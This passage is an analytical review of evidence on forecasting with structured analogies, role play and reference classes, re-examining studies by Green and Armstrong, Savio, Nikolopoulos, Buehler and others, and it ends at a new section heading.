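Of the 106 "unaided" forecasts used for comparison, 44 came from experts whom Green and Armstrong had asked to use structured analogies but who couldn't think of any precedent. Green and Armstrong point out that these forecasts were slightly more accurate than the rest, at 34%, so including them made the comparison harder for their method. But in the telephone and river disputes, *all* the unaided forecasts came from people who had tried to recall a precedent and failed. For the river dispute, which shows the largest gain, the test therefore compared experts who knew of a similar case with experts who didn't.

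Green and Armstrong's figures allow a fairer comparison. In six conflicts, some experts were asked for unaided judgement from the start, and their forecasts were right 32% of the time on average. In the same conflicts, the experts asked to use structured analogies were right 43% of the time, counting those who recalled no precedents and just gave their own view. The gain is 11 points instead of 14. So the result doesn't depend on how Green and Armstrong classified the people who recalled no precedents, but it still depends on the two groups having been similar to begin with.

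This way of counting is also closer to what an administrator would face. Experts came up with no precedent in 44 of 141 attempts, or 31%. An administrator can replace those experts, as Green and Armstrong suggest, but has to allow for the replacements when recruiting.

The test differed from real use of the method in two other ways. Green and Armstrong recommend using at least five experts, but their percentages are for individual experts' forecasts. A panel that took the most common forecast would have been right in the football, river and nurses' disputes, where more than half of the forecasts were correct, and wrong about the takeover. In the other four conflicts, its accuracy would have depended on how the wrong forecasts were spread across the other outcomes. Green also says that the lists of outcomes for six of the conflicts were written after the conflicts ended, whereas someone forecasting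 a live dispute can't be sure that the real outcome is on the list.

### Are two precedents better than one?

Green and Armstrong also split the forecasts by how many precedents the expert listed. The last row of this table is a subset of the row above it.

| Precedents the expert listed | Correct | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 44 |
| One | 38% | 53 |
| Two or more | 56% | 44 |
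| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% | 23 |

Experts with one precedent did little better than experts with none. Nearly all of the method's advantage came from experts who listed two or more. In six of the eight conflicts, they did better than those who listed only one (P = 0.02, one-tailed). Compared with chance, error was 15% lower for experts with one precedent, 39% lower for those with two or more, and 42% lower for those with three or more.

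Green and Armstrong only observed how many precedents each expert listed, so their test doesn't show that people should combine several precedents instead of relying on one. They asked all of these experts for as many as possible, and some could think of more than others. An expert who can recall three takeovers probably knows more about takeovers than one who can recall a single case, and might have made a better forecast without any method.

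The rule used only the top-rated precedent unless there was a tie. If having several precedents did improve the forecasts, it was probably because experts could pick the closest match, while an expert with only one precedent had to use it, however poor the match. That would be a good reason to look beyond Milford Haven, but it is a different benefit from the one that comes from weighing several precedents against each other.

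Researchers could separate these explanations by asking a random half of the experts for one precedent and the other half for at least three. If the second group did better, the wider search must have helped. They could then apply two rules to the second group's precedents, one that uses only the closest precedent and one that uses all of them.

Direct experience also seemed to improve accuracy. Forecasts that used a precedent from the expert's own life, or from that of someone close such as a wife or brother-in-law, were right 49% of the time, compared with 37% when the expert knew the precedent only from other people's accounts (P = 0.07, one-tailed). Experts who had two or more precedents and direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time, compared with 39% for everyone else who listed a precedent.

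The 60% is the most impressive number in the study and appears in the abstract, but it comes from only 23 forecasts, fewer than three per conflict. Even if those forecasts were independent of each other, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 40% and 80%. The expert who filled in the takeover questionnaire had three precedents and direct experience of the closest one, and the forecast was still wrong. Green and Armstrong also split the experts in several ways, with some surprising results. Structured forecasts from people with five or more years in conflict management reduced error by 21% compared with chance, while those from people with less experience reduced it by 26%. Experts who rated themselves as more familiar with similar conflicts also did worse than those who rated themselves lower (16% against 31%). When researchers try many splits on a small sample, some will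 look good by luck, so the 60% needs a new test before anyone relies on it.

### Does a fixed rule do better than the experts?

Green and Armstrong asked the experts to make their own forecasts after listing and rating their precedents. This variant is now called semi-structured analogies. The experts' forecasts were right 42% of the time, better than unaided judgement (P = 0.06, one-tailed) but slightly worse than the 46% that the rule achieved with the same precedents.

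In 22 cases, experts made forecasts that were inconsistent with the precedents they had listed. Those forecasts were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time. This fits the idea that people collect evidence and then fail to use it, but the gap amounts to just four or five forecasts. An expert can also have a good reason to overrule a precedent, such as a flaw shared by all the precedents that come to mind. The evidence that experts should let the rule make the final forecast is much weaker than the evidence that they should list precedents.

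Green and Armstrong then tried four rules that used all 210 of the precedents for which they had a rating and an outcome:

- The first rule chose the outcome that the most precedents pointed to, and was right 40% of the time.
- The second added up the similarity ratings for each outcome and chose the highest total (39%).
- The third divided each expert's precedents among the outcomes in proportion to their share of that expert's ratings (40%).
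- The fourth did the same with the *average* rating for each outcome instead of the total (39%).

For the takeover questionnaire, the third and fourth rules both give the split of 8/15, 4/15 and 3/15, because only one precedent points to each outcome. The rules can give different results when several precedents point to the same outcome, because one uses total ratings, which rise with each added precedent, and the other uses averages. Suppose an expert rates one precedent with outcome C at 8 and two with outcome D at 5 each. D has the higher total (10 to 8), but C has the higher average (8 to 5).

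All four rules did worse than using only the top-rated precedent, which scored 46%. This is the study's most direct evidence on whether combining precedents makes forecasts more accurate, and it suggests that combining them doesn't. Adding weaker matches to a strong one could well make the forecast worse.

However, the comparison is unfair to the third and fourth rules if their scores are the share of the forecast that fell on the correct outcome. If the shares from the takeover questionnaire were perfect probabilities, then in 15 such cases C would happen eight times, D four times and B three times. Someone who always forecast C would be right 53% of the time. Someone who forecast the probabilities would get credit for 8/15 when C happened, 4/15 when D happened and 3/15 when B happened, for an average of (8/15)² + (4/15)² + (3/15)², or 40%. Perfect probabilities would therefore score worse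 than always forecasting C, because this scoring method gives no credit for admitting uncertainty. The Brier score would have been a better test.

Working with other people didn't help either. Experts who worked alone were right 44% of the time (75 forecasts), and those who collaborated were right 42% of the time (22 forecasts), even though the collaborators spent longer (a median of 45 minutes instead of 30) and had more experience (a median of 14 years instead of 5). Green and Armstrong recommend that experts work individually because it takes less time. That is a better reason than the accuracy results, since a test with only 22 collaborative forecasts, from people who organised their discussions however they liked, could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

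Role-playing was more accurate than structured analogies in these experiments. Green had students play the parties to the same eight conflicts, and the students' decisions matched the real ones 62% of the time.

### Did the method make experts suitably confident?

The test measured accuracy but not calibration. The main rule predicts an outcome without a probability. Its predictions were right only 46% of the time, so anyone who treated them as certain would have been badly overconfident. The instructions allowed experts to give percentages instead of choosing one outcome, but the results in the working paper count only correct answers.

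In 2007 Green and Armstrong published a companion article on the value of expertise in forecasting conflicts, which its publisher, INFORMS, summarised in the press release *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* (2007). Experts made 106 unaided forecasts about the eight conflicts, and 32% were right. Undergraduates made 169 and got 29% right. Experts with less than five years' experience did better than those with more (36% against 29%), much as they did with structured analogies.

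The experts were no more accurate when they were more confident. Their 68 high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time, which is no better than chance, and their 35 low-confidence forecasts were right 41% of the time.

The difference between 28% and 41% may be due to chance. With so few forecasts, a gap at least that wide, in either direction, would occur about one time in five even if confidence had nothing to do with accuracy. It is therefore safer to say that confident experts were no more accurate than the others, rather than that they were less accurate.

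Green and Armstrong measured the experts' confidence by asking how likely they would be to change their forecast if they spent more time on it, from 0 ("almost no chance") to 10 ("practically certain"). The experts never stated how likely they were to be right. An expert who thought the outcome was close to a coin toss could still answer 0 because more thought wouldn't help, so these answers can't be used to calculate by how many percentage points the experts were overconfident.

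The questionnaire for structured analogies included the same question. The expert who forecast the takeover from three precedents answered 0. The working paper gives no overall results for this question, so we can't tell whether listing precedents made people more or less sure of themselves. Either is plausible, because an expert whose three precedents had different outcomes has a reason to doubt the forecast, but may feel certain if they all ended the same way.

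Green and Armstrong suggest that an administrator combining several experts' forecasts might give more weight to the confident ones. The results for unaided judgement are a reason to test this before using it, because in those conflicts the more confident forecasts were right less often.

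## Did later tests confirm the method, and how does it compare with other ways of using experts?

Green and Armstrong gave their experts a short list of ways each conflict could end, so an administrator could take the forecast directly from the closest precedent. Governments often need to forecast a quantity instead, such as the share of drivers who will take up a subsidy. Most of the later tests involve such forecasts and use a looser version of the method.

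### Why later researchers dropped the rule

In *Forecasting the Effectiveness of Policy Implementation Strategies*, Savio (2010) gives two reasons for using semi-structured analogies, in which the experts make the final forecast rather than a rule. First, experts often remember a similar policy but not its result as a figure, so the rule has no data to use. Second, even when they can match the result to one of several ranges, the rule produces only a range, while an official choosing between policies wants a single number.

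In Green and Armstrong's test, the experts' own forecasts were slightly less accurate than those produced by the rule, so a lack of gain in a semi-structured test doesn't prove that the full method would also have failed.

### Four experiments on green subsidies and scrapped cars

Savio ran five experiments and used the third only to improve his materials. In the other four, some people forecast unaided and others listed precedents first. For each of three policies, he divided the average error of those who listed precedents by the average error of those who didn't. He then took the geometric mean of the three ratios, so a result below 1 means that those who listed precedents were more accurate overall.

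| Who took part | What they forecast | Error relative to unaided judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 31 business students | Effects of a hybrid-car tax credit, a car-emissions strategy and a laptop subsidy | 1.01 |
| Environment officials at a European institution | The same | 1.22 |
| Business students | Uptake of three schemes that paid people to scrap old cars | 0.99 |
| Ten experts, five per method | The same | 0.93 |

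Precedents made no difference to how well the students did and seem to have made the officials do worse. Savio points out that a contact had chosen the officials partly because their offices were close by. Most of them specialised in subjects such as nature and biodiversity, and they struggled to recall anything relevant. That was a fair reason to try again with better-qualified people. But he contacted more than 90 of them and got only ten usable replies, which is too few to show that expertise made the difference.

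The experts' result also depends on how one averages. Their relative error was 0.62 for the Canadian scheme, 0.80 for the French one and 1.64 for the American one, which gives (0.62 × 0.80 × 1.64)^(1/3) ≈ 0.93. In plain percentage points, though, the experts with precedents were off by 14.0 on average and the unaided experts by 11.2. The geometric mean treats the three schemes as equally important, while the plain average is dominated by the American scheme, where both groups had their largest average error. (One figure in the Canadian results looks like a slip. Savio gives one expert's error as 12.33 points, but his table of percentage errors implies 4.63. Correcting it would lower 0.93 to about 0.82, and the plain average would still favour unaided judgement.)

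The American scheme shows how precedents can mislead. Savio asked what share of a $3 billion budget the government would spend in four months. The answer was 93%, which fell in the highest of five ranges. None of the five experts' closest precedents pointed to that range, and three pointed to the lowest. The experts had probably just worked through the Canadian and French schemes, which were much smaller. For those schemes, Savio had asked about a share of vehicles rather than a share of a budget. Many of the experts used some of the same precedents for all three schemes, and Savio suspects that they never adjusted to the new question.

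He also worked out what Green and Armstrong's rule would have forecast. Across 15 forecasts, the rule gave the right range eight times and the experts nine times. The experts departed from the rule in six forecasts. In three of those only the experts were right, in two only the rule was right, and in one both were wrong. So the rule did not beat the experts here, although it had in Green and Armstrong's test.

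Savio nevertheless suggests making experts "obey" their closest precedent. When that precedent pointed to the right range, their numerical forecasts were off by 5 points on average, compared with 24 when it pointed to the wrong one. This is good evidence that apt precedents help, but nobody knows beforehand which precedents are apt, and two experts got the American scheme right by ignoring their closest one.

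Nor did more precedents go with better forecasts. One expert named three for every scheme and had the largest average error of the five.

Savio and his supervisor Nikolopoulos had published the first student experiment separately as a pilot. They called its results encouraging because the average error was 48% with precedents and 53% without, although their statistical test found no difference between the methods. Most of the gap comes from one policy with very large errors. When the students worked alone, those with precedents did slightly worse on the other two policies. *A strategic forecasting framework for governmental decision-making and planning* (Savio and Nikolopoulos, 2013) then proposed structured analogies as a tool for officials choosing between policies. The thesis supports this proposal more for the method's speed and cost than for its accuracy.

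### Experts alone, by post and over dinner

The most informative of the later tests compares four ways of using experts. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, took two programmes run by an EU government. One gave university students up to €400 towards a laptop. The other gave parents of high-school pupils free training in internet safety, a certificate if they passed an exam, and two months of broadband. The ministry invited 300 experts, and 55 took part:

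- Twenty made unaided forecasts.
- Twenty used semi-structured analogies.
- Ten formed a *Delphi* panel, in which experts forecast anonymously, receive a summary of everyone's answers and may then revise their own. This panel had two rounds by e-mail. The summary gave the average, the highest and lowest forecasts, and the reasons for those two.
- Five formed a discussion group. They met in a restaurant for three hours with a facilitator, first used semi-structured analogies alone, then compared precedents aloud and agreed on a forecast.

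The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true figure.

| Quantity | Truth | Unaided | Semi-structured analogies | Delphi | Discussion group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who bought a laptop | 87% | 12 | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| Weeks until half the students had joined | 3.5 | 214 | 146 | 111 | 71 |
| Parents trained | 52% | 47 | 41 | 27 | 5 |
| Parents certified | 31% | 56 | 44 | 36 | 36 |
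| Parents who took the broadband | 15% | 146 | 191 | 167 | 100 |
| **Average** | | **95.0** | **87.0** | **69.4** | **43.3** |
| **Reduction in error** | | | **8.4%** | **27.0%** | **54.4%** |

The 8.4% for semi-structured analogies depends on the question about weeks. Excluding that question, the average error is 72% with precedents and 65% without them, so the method does worse. Percentage errors can become very large when the true figure is small, so a few people who expected the laptop scheme to take months are enough to shift the average substantially.

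Nikolopoulos and colleagues also divided the experts into high and low expertise, using their experience and how they rated themselves. They conclude that the method works better as expertise rises, but their own figures suggest otherwise. Averaging the five percentage errors within each group gives this:

| | Unaided | Semi-structured analogies |
|---|---|---|
| Low expertise | 125 (11 people) | 86 (12 people) |
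| High expertise | 59 (9 people) | 89 (8 people) |

The better experts did worse with precedents than without them. With eight or nine people in each group, this could easily be luck, but it is the opposite of what Savio hoped to find.

The Delphi panel helps show how much luck affected the results. In its first round, the panel used the same method as the unaided group, but its average error was 76%, 20% lower than the unaided group's 95%. That difference is more than twice the gain credited to precedents. It also means that most of the panel's 27% advantage existed before anyone saw feedback. Feedback then reduced the error to 69%, entirely because the more expert members revised their forecasts.

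Something similar is true of the discussion group, whose members Nikolopoulos and colleagues had picked because they were all highly expert. When they forecast alone, before the discussion, their average error was 64%. More than half of the gap between them and the unaided experts was therefore not due to discussion.

Part of the remaining gap comes from how the scores were calculated. The group's score is the error of one agreed forecast, while the other scores are averages of individual errors. Suppose two experts forecast that 40% and 64% of parents will take the training, and the truth is 52%. Each is wrong by 12 points, but their average is right. Averaging the 20 unaided forecasts would have given a fairer comparison for the group, and it would have required no new forecasts.

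Nikolopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small. To check the results, they removed a random tenth of the data ten times, and the same methods performed best each time. This shows that the ranking didn't depend on a few experts, but it can't make up for having only one discussion group and five questions about two programmes.

The discussion clearly gave people more precedents to work with. The 20 experts working alone recalled about 16 in total for the laptop programme and 15 for the training programme, less than one each. The five in the restaurant had three to work with for the laptop programme and four for the training programme. So the semi-structured arm of this test hardly shows what happens when someone weighs several precedents, because most people in it had one or none. The few who recalled two or three seemed more accurate, as in Green and Armstrong's test,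 but again they may have known more.

Other evidence on discussion is mixed. Green and Armstrong's experts did no better when they collaborated. In Savio's pilot, small groups of students using precedents had a lower average error than individuals (39% against 50%) but a higher median error (41% against 24%).

### Precedents didn't fix the ranges

Unlike Green and Armstrong, Nikolopoulos and colleagues asked experts for a range they were 90% sure would contain the truth. If the experts had been well calibrated, about 90% of these ranges would have contained it.

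| Who gave the ranges | Ranges that contained the truth |
|---|---|
| Unaided experts | 38 of 100 (38%) |
| Experts using semi-structured analogies | 36 of 100 (36%) |
| Delphi panel, first round (also unaided) | 27 of 50 (54%) |
| Discussion group members, before talking | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Discussion group, agreed ranges | 4 of 5 (80%) |

This is severe overconfidence, and listing precedents did not reduce it. The unaided experts' low score is a sign that they were too certain, not that they were uncertain, as Nikolopoulos and colleagues conclude. People who feel uncertain give wide ranges, which are more likely to contain the right answer.

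A precedent could leave an expert's range too narrow. An expert who remembers a subsidy that 60% of people took up may start from that number and set the range a few points either side of it. One case doesn't show how much take-up varies between such schemes. Two or three cases with different results would give some idea, but hardly any of the experts had that many.

The discussion group's four out of five is the only encouraging figure here. Working alone, its members had done as badly as everyone else, and hearing each other's precedents may have shown them how far apart reasonable forecasts could be. But five ranges are very few. If the group's true rate had been no better than the unaided experts' 38%, it would still have had about a 7% chance of getting four or more right, even if the five questions had been independent, which they weren't. Nikolopoulos and colleagues also don't report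 how wide the ranges were, and a group can score well by agreeing on ranges too wide to be useful.

The 54% in the table isn't evidence for the Delphi method either, because it comes from the round before the feedback. There are no figures for the ranges after the feedback.

### A space mission and a claim of 40%

In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami tested the semi-structured method on a disguised space mission. They described a European spacecraft that would study another planet and put a probe on its surface, and asked MBA students to what extent it would achieve five scientific objectives. The students chose between five ranges, from 0–20% to 81–100%. Two yes-or-no questions, on whether the mission would find water and take close-up pictures, were useless for comparing methods because everyone got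 them right.

Unaided students chose the right range 22.6% of the time, students using semi-structured analogies 27.3%, and discussion groups 57.1%. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. By Green and Armstrong's formula, semi-structured analogies reduced error by 6% compared with unaided judgment, and group discussion reduced it by 45%.

These percentages come from small samples. The abstract mentions 55 participants, but the first percentage matches 12 of the 53 who made unaided forecasts. The second matches 12 of 44, although Litsiou and colleagues put that group at 45. If these matches are right, 12 people were correct each time, and the percentage rose because fewer people answered. The third matches four of seven groups, although there were eight. If each of seven groups had only a 27% chance of being right, four or more would still be right about 9% of the time.

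The order of the test is a bigger problem. The same class answered the same question three times, first unaided in five minutes, then with precedents in 15 minutes two days later, and then in groups about a week after the start. Any improvement could come from having more time to think. The groups also had laptops and internet access, so they could have looked up the mission that the disguise was meant to hide. Litsiou and colleagues report nothing about confidence.

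They do report that a 2018 review by Armstrong and Green found a much larger benefit, with structured analogies reducing error by an average of 40% across ten comparisons from three studies. That is hard to reconcile with the main results, since Green and Armstrong's own test gave a 21% reduction and Nikolopoulos and colleagues' gave 8.4%.

Litsiou and colleagues don't list the ten comparisons. Suppose eight of them were Green and Armstrong's eight conflicts, with their overall error reduction of 21%. Even if the other two comparisons had eliminated error, the average would be (8 × 21 + 2 × 100)/10, or about 37%. An average of 40% would require a more favourable result than the 21%. Litsiou and colleagues may have used the small set of forecasts by experts who had at least two precedents and direct experience of the closest. Those forecasts were right 60% of the time, against 32% for unaided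 judgement, which is a 41% reduction in error. Another candidate is the discussion group's 54%, which isn't a result for precedents alone. Whichever it was, nobody should expect a 40% improvement from asking a few experts to list precedents.

### Eight minutes of training

In all these tests, researchers told people to use precedents for a particular forecast. In *Superforecasting reality check*, Katsagounos, Thomakos and colleagues (2020) instead taught people about precedents and then left them to forecast as they liked. They ran a tournament from November 2016 to July 2017 with 14 questions about world politics, such as whether the United States would formally ask to leave the UN climate convention by the end of May. Participants gave probabilities, which they could update, and received Brier scores.

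Everyone had 40 minutes of training in biases, statistics and probability. A randomly chosen group had another 20 minutes, 12 on breaking a forecast into parts and eight on structured analogies. Among the people who finished, 20% of those with the extra training (22 of 109) were consistently in the top quarter, compared with 16% of those without it (14 of 86). The typical score was also slightly better with the extra training, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

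Random assignment and Brier scores make this a better design than most of the others, but it is a weak test of the method. It can't separate the effect of the eight minutes of training on precedents from that of the 12 minutes on breaking forecasts down, and people may not have used either technique. Katsagounos and colleagues started with 314 people in two equal groups, so roughly 69% finished with the extra training and 55% without it. If less committed people were more likely to stay in one group than in the other, the comparison is no longer quite random. A brief lesson probably makes at most a small difference.

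### Acting out the conflict

Role play remains the strongest alternative when a forecast depends on what a few opposing parties will decide. Green's role-playing students, who had no special knowledge of conflicts, scored 62% on the eight conflicts. Their error was 44% lower than that of unaided experts, about twice the reduction that structured analogies achieved.

A likely reason is that role players have to respond to each other. An expert forecasting a pay dispute alone must imagine what the union will do after the employer refuses, and then what the employer will do next. Students playing the two sides act out these responses, and nobody has to find a past dispute that fits. This also limits what role play can forecast, because a handful of students can stand in for the nurses and their employer, but not for the thousands of parents deciding whether to take a course in internet safety.

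Role play could also help forecasters judge how confident to be, if several groups act out the same conflict. They have more reason to expect a settlement that nine groups in ten reach than one that five in ten reach. But students who misunderstand the employer in the same way will agree and still be wrong, so forecasters would have to check these shares against real outcomes before treating them as probabilities.

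## Are a few chosen precedents better than a whole class of past cases?

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team designing a course on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. He asked each member how long it would take to submit a draft of the textbook, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then he asked the team's curriculum expert what had happened to other teams at the same stage. The expert thought about 40% had given up. He couldn't remember any that had finished in less than seven years or needed more than ten, and he rated the present team slightly below average. According to *The outside view*, the team delivered the textbook after eight years and nobody ever used it.

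Moments earlier, the expert had given much the same estimate as everyone else. He knew about the other teams but hadn't thought of them as evidence.

The teams he remembered are a *reference class*, a set of past cases that meet a stated criterion and whose distribution of outcomes serves as a forecast. Here the criterion was being a curriculum team at a similar stage. Kahneman and his colleagues call forecasting from such a class the *outside view*, and forecasting from the details of the case being predicted the *inside view*. The structured analogies method falls somewhere between the two, since each expert recalls only a few past cases.

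The teams that finished had all taken between seven and ten years, so any one of them would have given Kahneman's team a much better forecast of how long its work would take than 18 to 30 months. But a single team either finishes or gives up, so you would need many teams to learn that 40% of them fail. The more the outcomes of similar cases vary, the more a whole class adds.

The story is only an anecdote, and people retell it because the outside view proved right. The expert's figures also came from memory, and he didn't say how many teams he was thinking of.

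### Remembering the past isn't enough

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, studied the same mistake in students. The *planning fallacy* is believing that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late. The researchers asked 37 students when they would hand in their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 55.5, and only 30% finished by the date they had predicted. Fewer than half finished even by the date they had given for the case in which everything went as badly as it could.

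Other students thought aloud while they made their forecasts. About 74% of their thoughts were about how the work would go, and 7% were about similar work they had done before.

In the main experiment, which Green and Armstrong found when they looked for earlier evidence, 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. Buehler and colleagues randomly divided them into three groups. The first group just forecast when they would finish. Before forecasting, the second group recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. The third group did this too, then worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they kept to their usual habit, and described how that could happen.

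| | Forecast only | Recalled past assignments | Recalled them and linked them to this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 5.5 days | 5.3 days | 7.0 days |
| Actual time | 6.8 days | 6.3 days | 7.0 days |
| Average bias | 1.3 days too early | 1.0 day too early | 0.1 days too early |
| Average size of error | 1.8 days | 2.0 days | 1.9 days |
| Finished by the forecast time | 29% | 38% | 60% |

Recalling the past made little difference by itself. The students in the second group had just reported that they usually finished about a day before the deadline, but still expected to finish this assignment much earlier. Only the students who had to connect their past to the new task stopped being too optimistic.

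Their forecasts were no more accurate, though, because the average size of the error was about the same in all three groups. Students in the third group finished late about as often as early, so their errors cancelled out. This is still useful to anyone who relies on the forecast date, because these students were more likely to have finished by then, but it doesn't help predict which students will be late.

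The students' own records would also have been a poor forecast. Buehler and colleagues point out that the students would have been far too pessimistic if they had all assumed they would finish at their usual time. A one-hour tutorial may not have been much like the assignments they had in mind.

Another 123 students then forecast when members of the first group would finish. Almost half of them mentioned the other person's past experience, compared with 2% of the people doing the task. The observers' forecasts were too pessimistic by 1.7 days on average, and no more accurate than the first group's own. Observers who had seen the other person's usual finishing times made errors of nearly the same average size as those who had seen only the person's plans.

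It isn't certain that the past helped the third group. They had also written a story in which the work went more slowly than they hoped, and imagining a delay might have been enough to make them more cautious. Buehler and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't rule this out, because no group wrote such a story without referring to the past.

Using a reference class can make people less optimistic about their own work, but not reliably. Friesdorf (2020), in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, tested a fuller version of the outside view on people's personal projects. In two studies with 322 people, those who knew they tended to finish late did not make less optimistic forecasts for their next project. In four more studies with 1,425 people, instructions to use a reference class reduced optimism in three.

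### Investors and film studios

Even when people are given a class of past cases, a single case can distract them from it. *The outside view* describes a 2004 experiment by Freymuth and Ronan in which people chose between treatments for an invented disease. They saw each treatment's success rate and a story about one patient. When a treatment had a 90% success rate, 90% of people chose it if the story was of a success, but only 39% did if the story was of a failure. When a treatment had a 30% success rate, 78% chose it after a story of success and 7% after a story of failure.

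Film executives don't seem to look for a class of past films at all. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* reports that the head of a major studio said he typically used one earlier film to forecast a new film's revenue, and had never used more than two.

Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, ran two tests of whether a class of past cases works better than a few chosen precedents. The first, which is the most direct comparison of the two approaches, concerned decisions by private-equity investors, who buy companies to sell them later at a profit. Forming a reference class worked better than using a few analogies that the investor already knew.

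McKinsey Quarterly reports an exercise of this kind in which a private-equity group forecast the return on one of its current investments. The group first traced the steps that would lead to its targets, and the median forecast was about 50%. It then filled in a table comparing the investment with categories of similar ones. The forecast was more than double the return on the most similar investments, which must therefore have earned less than 25%. The article doesn't give the eventual return, so we can't tell how accurate the forecast was. Some investments do earn twice as much as similar ones, but the comparison showed that the group needed to explain why this one would.

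In the second test, which Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013) describe in *Deciding How to Decide*, two of them forecast the box-office revenue of 19 widely released films. Ordinary filmgoers read a short summary of each film and rated its similarity to earlier films. In McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’*, Lovallo says that the filmgoers saw little more than a poster and a line or two of description, and that the class contained 40 earlier films. The forecast was an average of the earlier films' revenues, with more similar films counting for more. On average, these forecasts were twice as accurate as those based on expert opinion and standard regression, which predicts revenue from a film's measurable features.

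If "twice as accurate" means half the average error, the gain is big, but 19 films is a small sample. A few films earn many times more than the rest, so one or two blockbusters could account for much of the difference in average error. Courtney and colleagues report that the method was particularly good at identifying films that would earn little. That makes sense if studios tend to compare every project with a hit.

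The filmgoers knew less about the business than the executives, but their job was easier because they didn't have to forecast revenue or remember what earlier films had earned. They also couldn't choose which films to compare, so they couldn't leave out the flops.

### Weighting each case by its similarity

The film forecasts used *similarity weighting*. If *x* is what each past case earned and *s* is how similar people rated it to the target, then

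forecast = (s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ).

Suppose there are only four earlier films, with invented ratings and revenues.

| Earlier film | Similarity (0–10) | Revenue | Similarity × revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | $120 million | 960 |
| B | 6 | $40 million | 240 |
| C | 4 | $30 million | 120 |
| D | 2 | $10 million | 20 |
| **Total** | **20** | **$200 million** | **1,340** |

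The similarity-weighted forecast is 1,340/20, or $67 million. Using only the closest film would give a forecast of $120 million, and a plain average would give 200/4, or $50 million.

Which of these forecasts is best depends on how well similarity predicts revenue. The plain average would be the sensible choice if the ratings meant nothing, but if revenue followed similarity very closely, including films B, C and D would make the forecast worse. The formula is a compromise between these extremes. Squaring the ratings first gives the closest film more weight and raises the forecast to $80 million, and using still higher powers moves it towards $120 million. Using one precedent and using a whole class are therefore two ends of a scale, and a forecaster can test different points on it against past films.

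In a large class, even a very good match can have little effect on the forecast. If one film has a rating of 10 and 39 others have a rating of 2, the best match counts for only 10/88, or 11%, of the forecast. The formula also can't produce a forecast higher than the result of the most successful film in the class, so it would never predict a record.

In Green and Armstrong's test, by contrast, four rules that combined an expert's precedents did worse than using the closest one alone. The two results are compatible. Green and Armstrong's experts recalled only about two precedents per forecast, while the filmgoers rated 40. Averaging also cancels out revenues that are too high and too low, but the experts' outcomes were categories, such as a strike or a settlement, which can't be averaged.

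Lovallo and Kahneman suggested another way to use a class in 2003. The forecaster chooses the class and finds the spread of its outcomes, then guesses where the target will fall within that spread. Next, the forecaster estimates how closely such guesses match real outcomes, as a correlation between 0 and 1, and moves the guess towards the class average accordingly. Suppose that similar films earn $40 million on average, that an executive expects a new one to earn $95 million, and that the correlation is 0.6. If the executive's guesses vary about as widely as real revenues, the forecast should keep 60% of the difference:

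40 + 0.6 × (95 − 40) = $73 million.

(Lovallo and Kahneman's own answer was $62 million, because they moved the guess 60% of the way to the average instead of 40%. By their formula, an executive whose guesses were always right would have to ignore them.)

This method lets people use what they know about the target, but only as far as their forecasting record justifies. An executive whose guesses don't correlate with revenue should forecast $40 million for every film in the class.

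### What forecasting tournaments found

The best-known evidence for the outside view comes from forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events in world politics and economics, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date. In an experiment reported in *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned some volunteers to less than an hour of training. Among other things, the training taught them to find *comparison classes* (another name for reference classes) and work out how often the event had happened in them. In each of the four years, trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than untrained forecasters'.

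This is good evidence that the training worked, though the figures cover only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, and the training may have affected who continued. It is much weaker evidence that comparison classes helped, because the same hour of training also covered averaging several estimates, updating forecasts, using statistical models and avoiding common biases such as overconfidence. Any of these could have improved the Brier scores. Chang and colleagues call for research into which parts of the training helped.

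Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, looked at the reasons forecasters wrote down. One question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range ballistic missile between 20 June and 30 September 2019. One forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, which is an inside view. Another wrote that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017, which is the beginning of an outside view.

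Karvetski and colleagues trained software to estimate the probability that a written explanation used a comparison class. In a 2019 tournament with 485 forecasters, those whose explanations scored higher were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.18). In the earlier tournaments, the correlation was 0.32, based on 1,948 yearly records. Differences in the use of comparison classes would then account for about 3% of the variation in accuracy in the 2019 tournament and 10% in the earlier ones.

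These correlations don't show that comparison classes made anyone more accurate. People who use them may also be cleverer or more careful, or spend longer on each question. People who wrote more also had much higher comparison-class scores and were slightly more accurate, although length predicted accuracy less well than the comparison-class score did. The software also measured the use of comparison classes only roughly. It relied on words such as "year", "average" and "than", and its scores correlated at 0.52 with human ratings. It may partly have been identifying people who like numbers.

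The randomised part of the data is more informative. At any given length, training raised the comparison-class score by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. This looks small, although Karvetski and colleagues describe it as strong. Putting people in teams raised the score by the same amount but improved accuracy twice as much as training did. If both treatments increased the use of comparison classes equally, something else must explain at least part of the gain from teams.

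The tournaments also didn't compare using a whole class of past cases with using a few well-chosen precedents. The untrained forecasters could use any method, and some surely used classes without being taught to. The results support asking how often something has happened, but we can't tell much from them about whether 40 cases are better than three.

### Which class?

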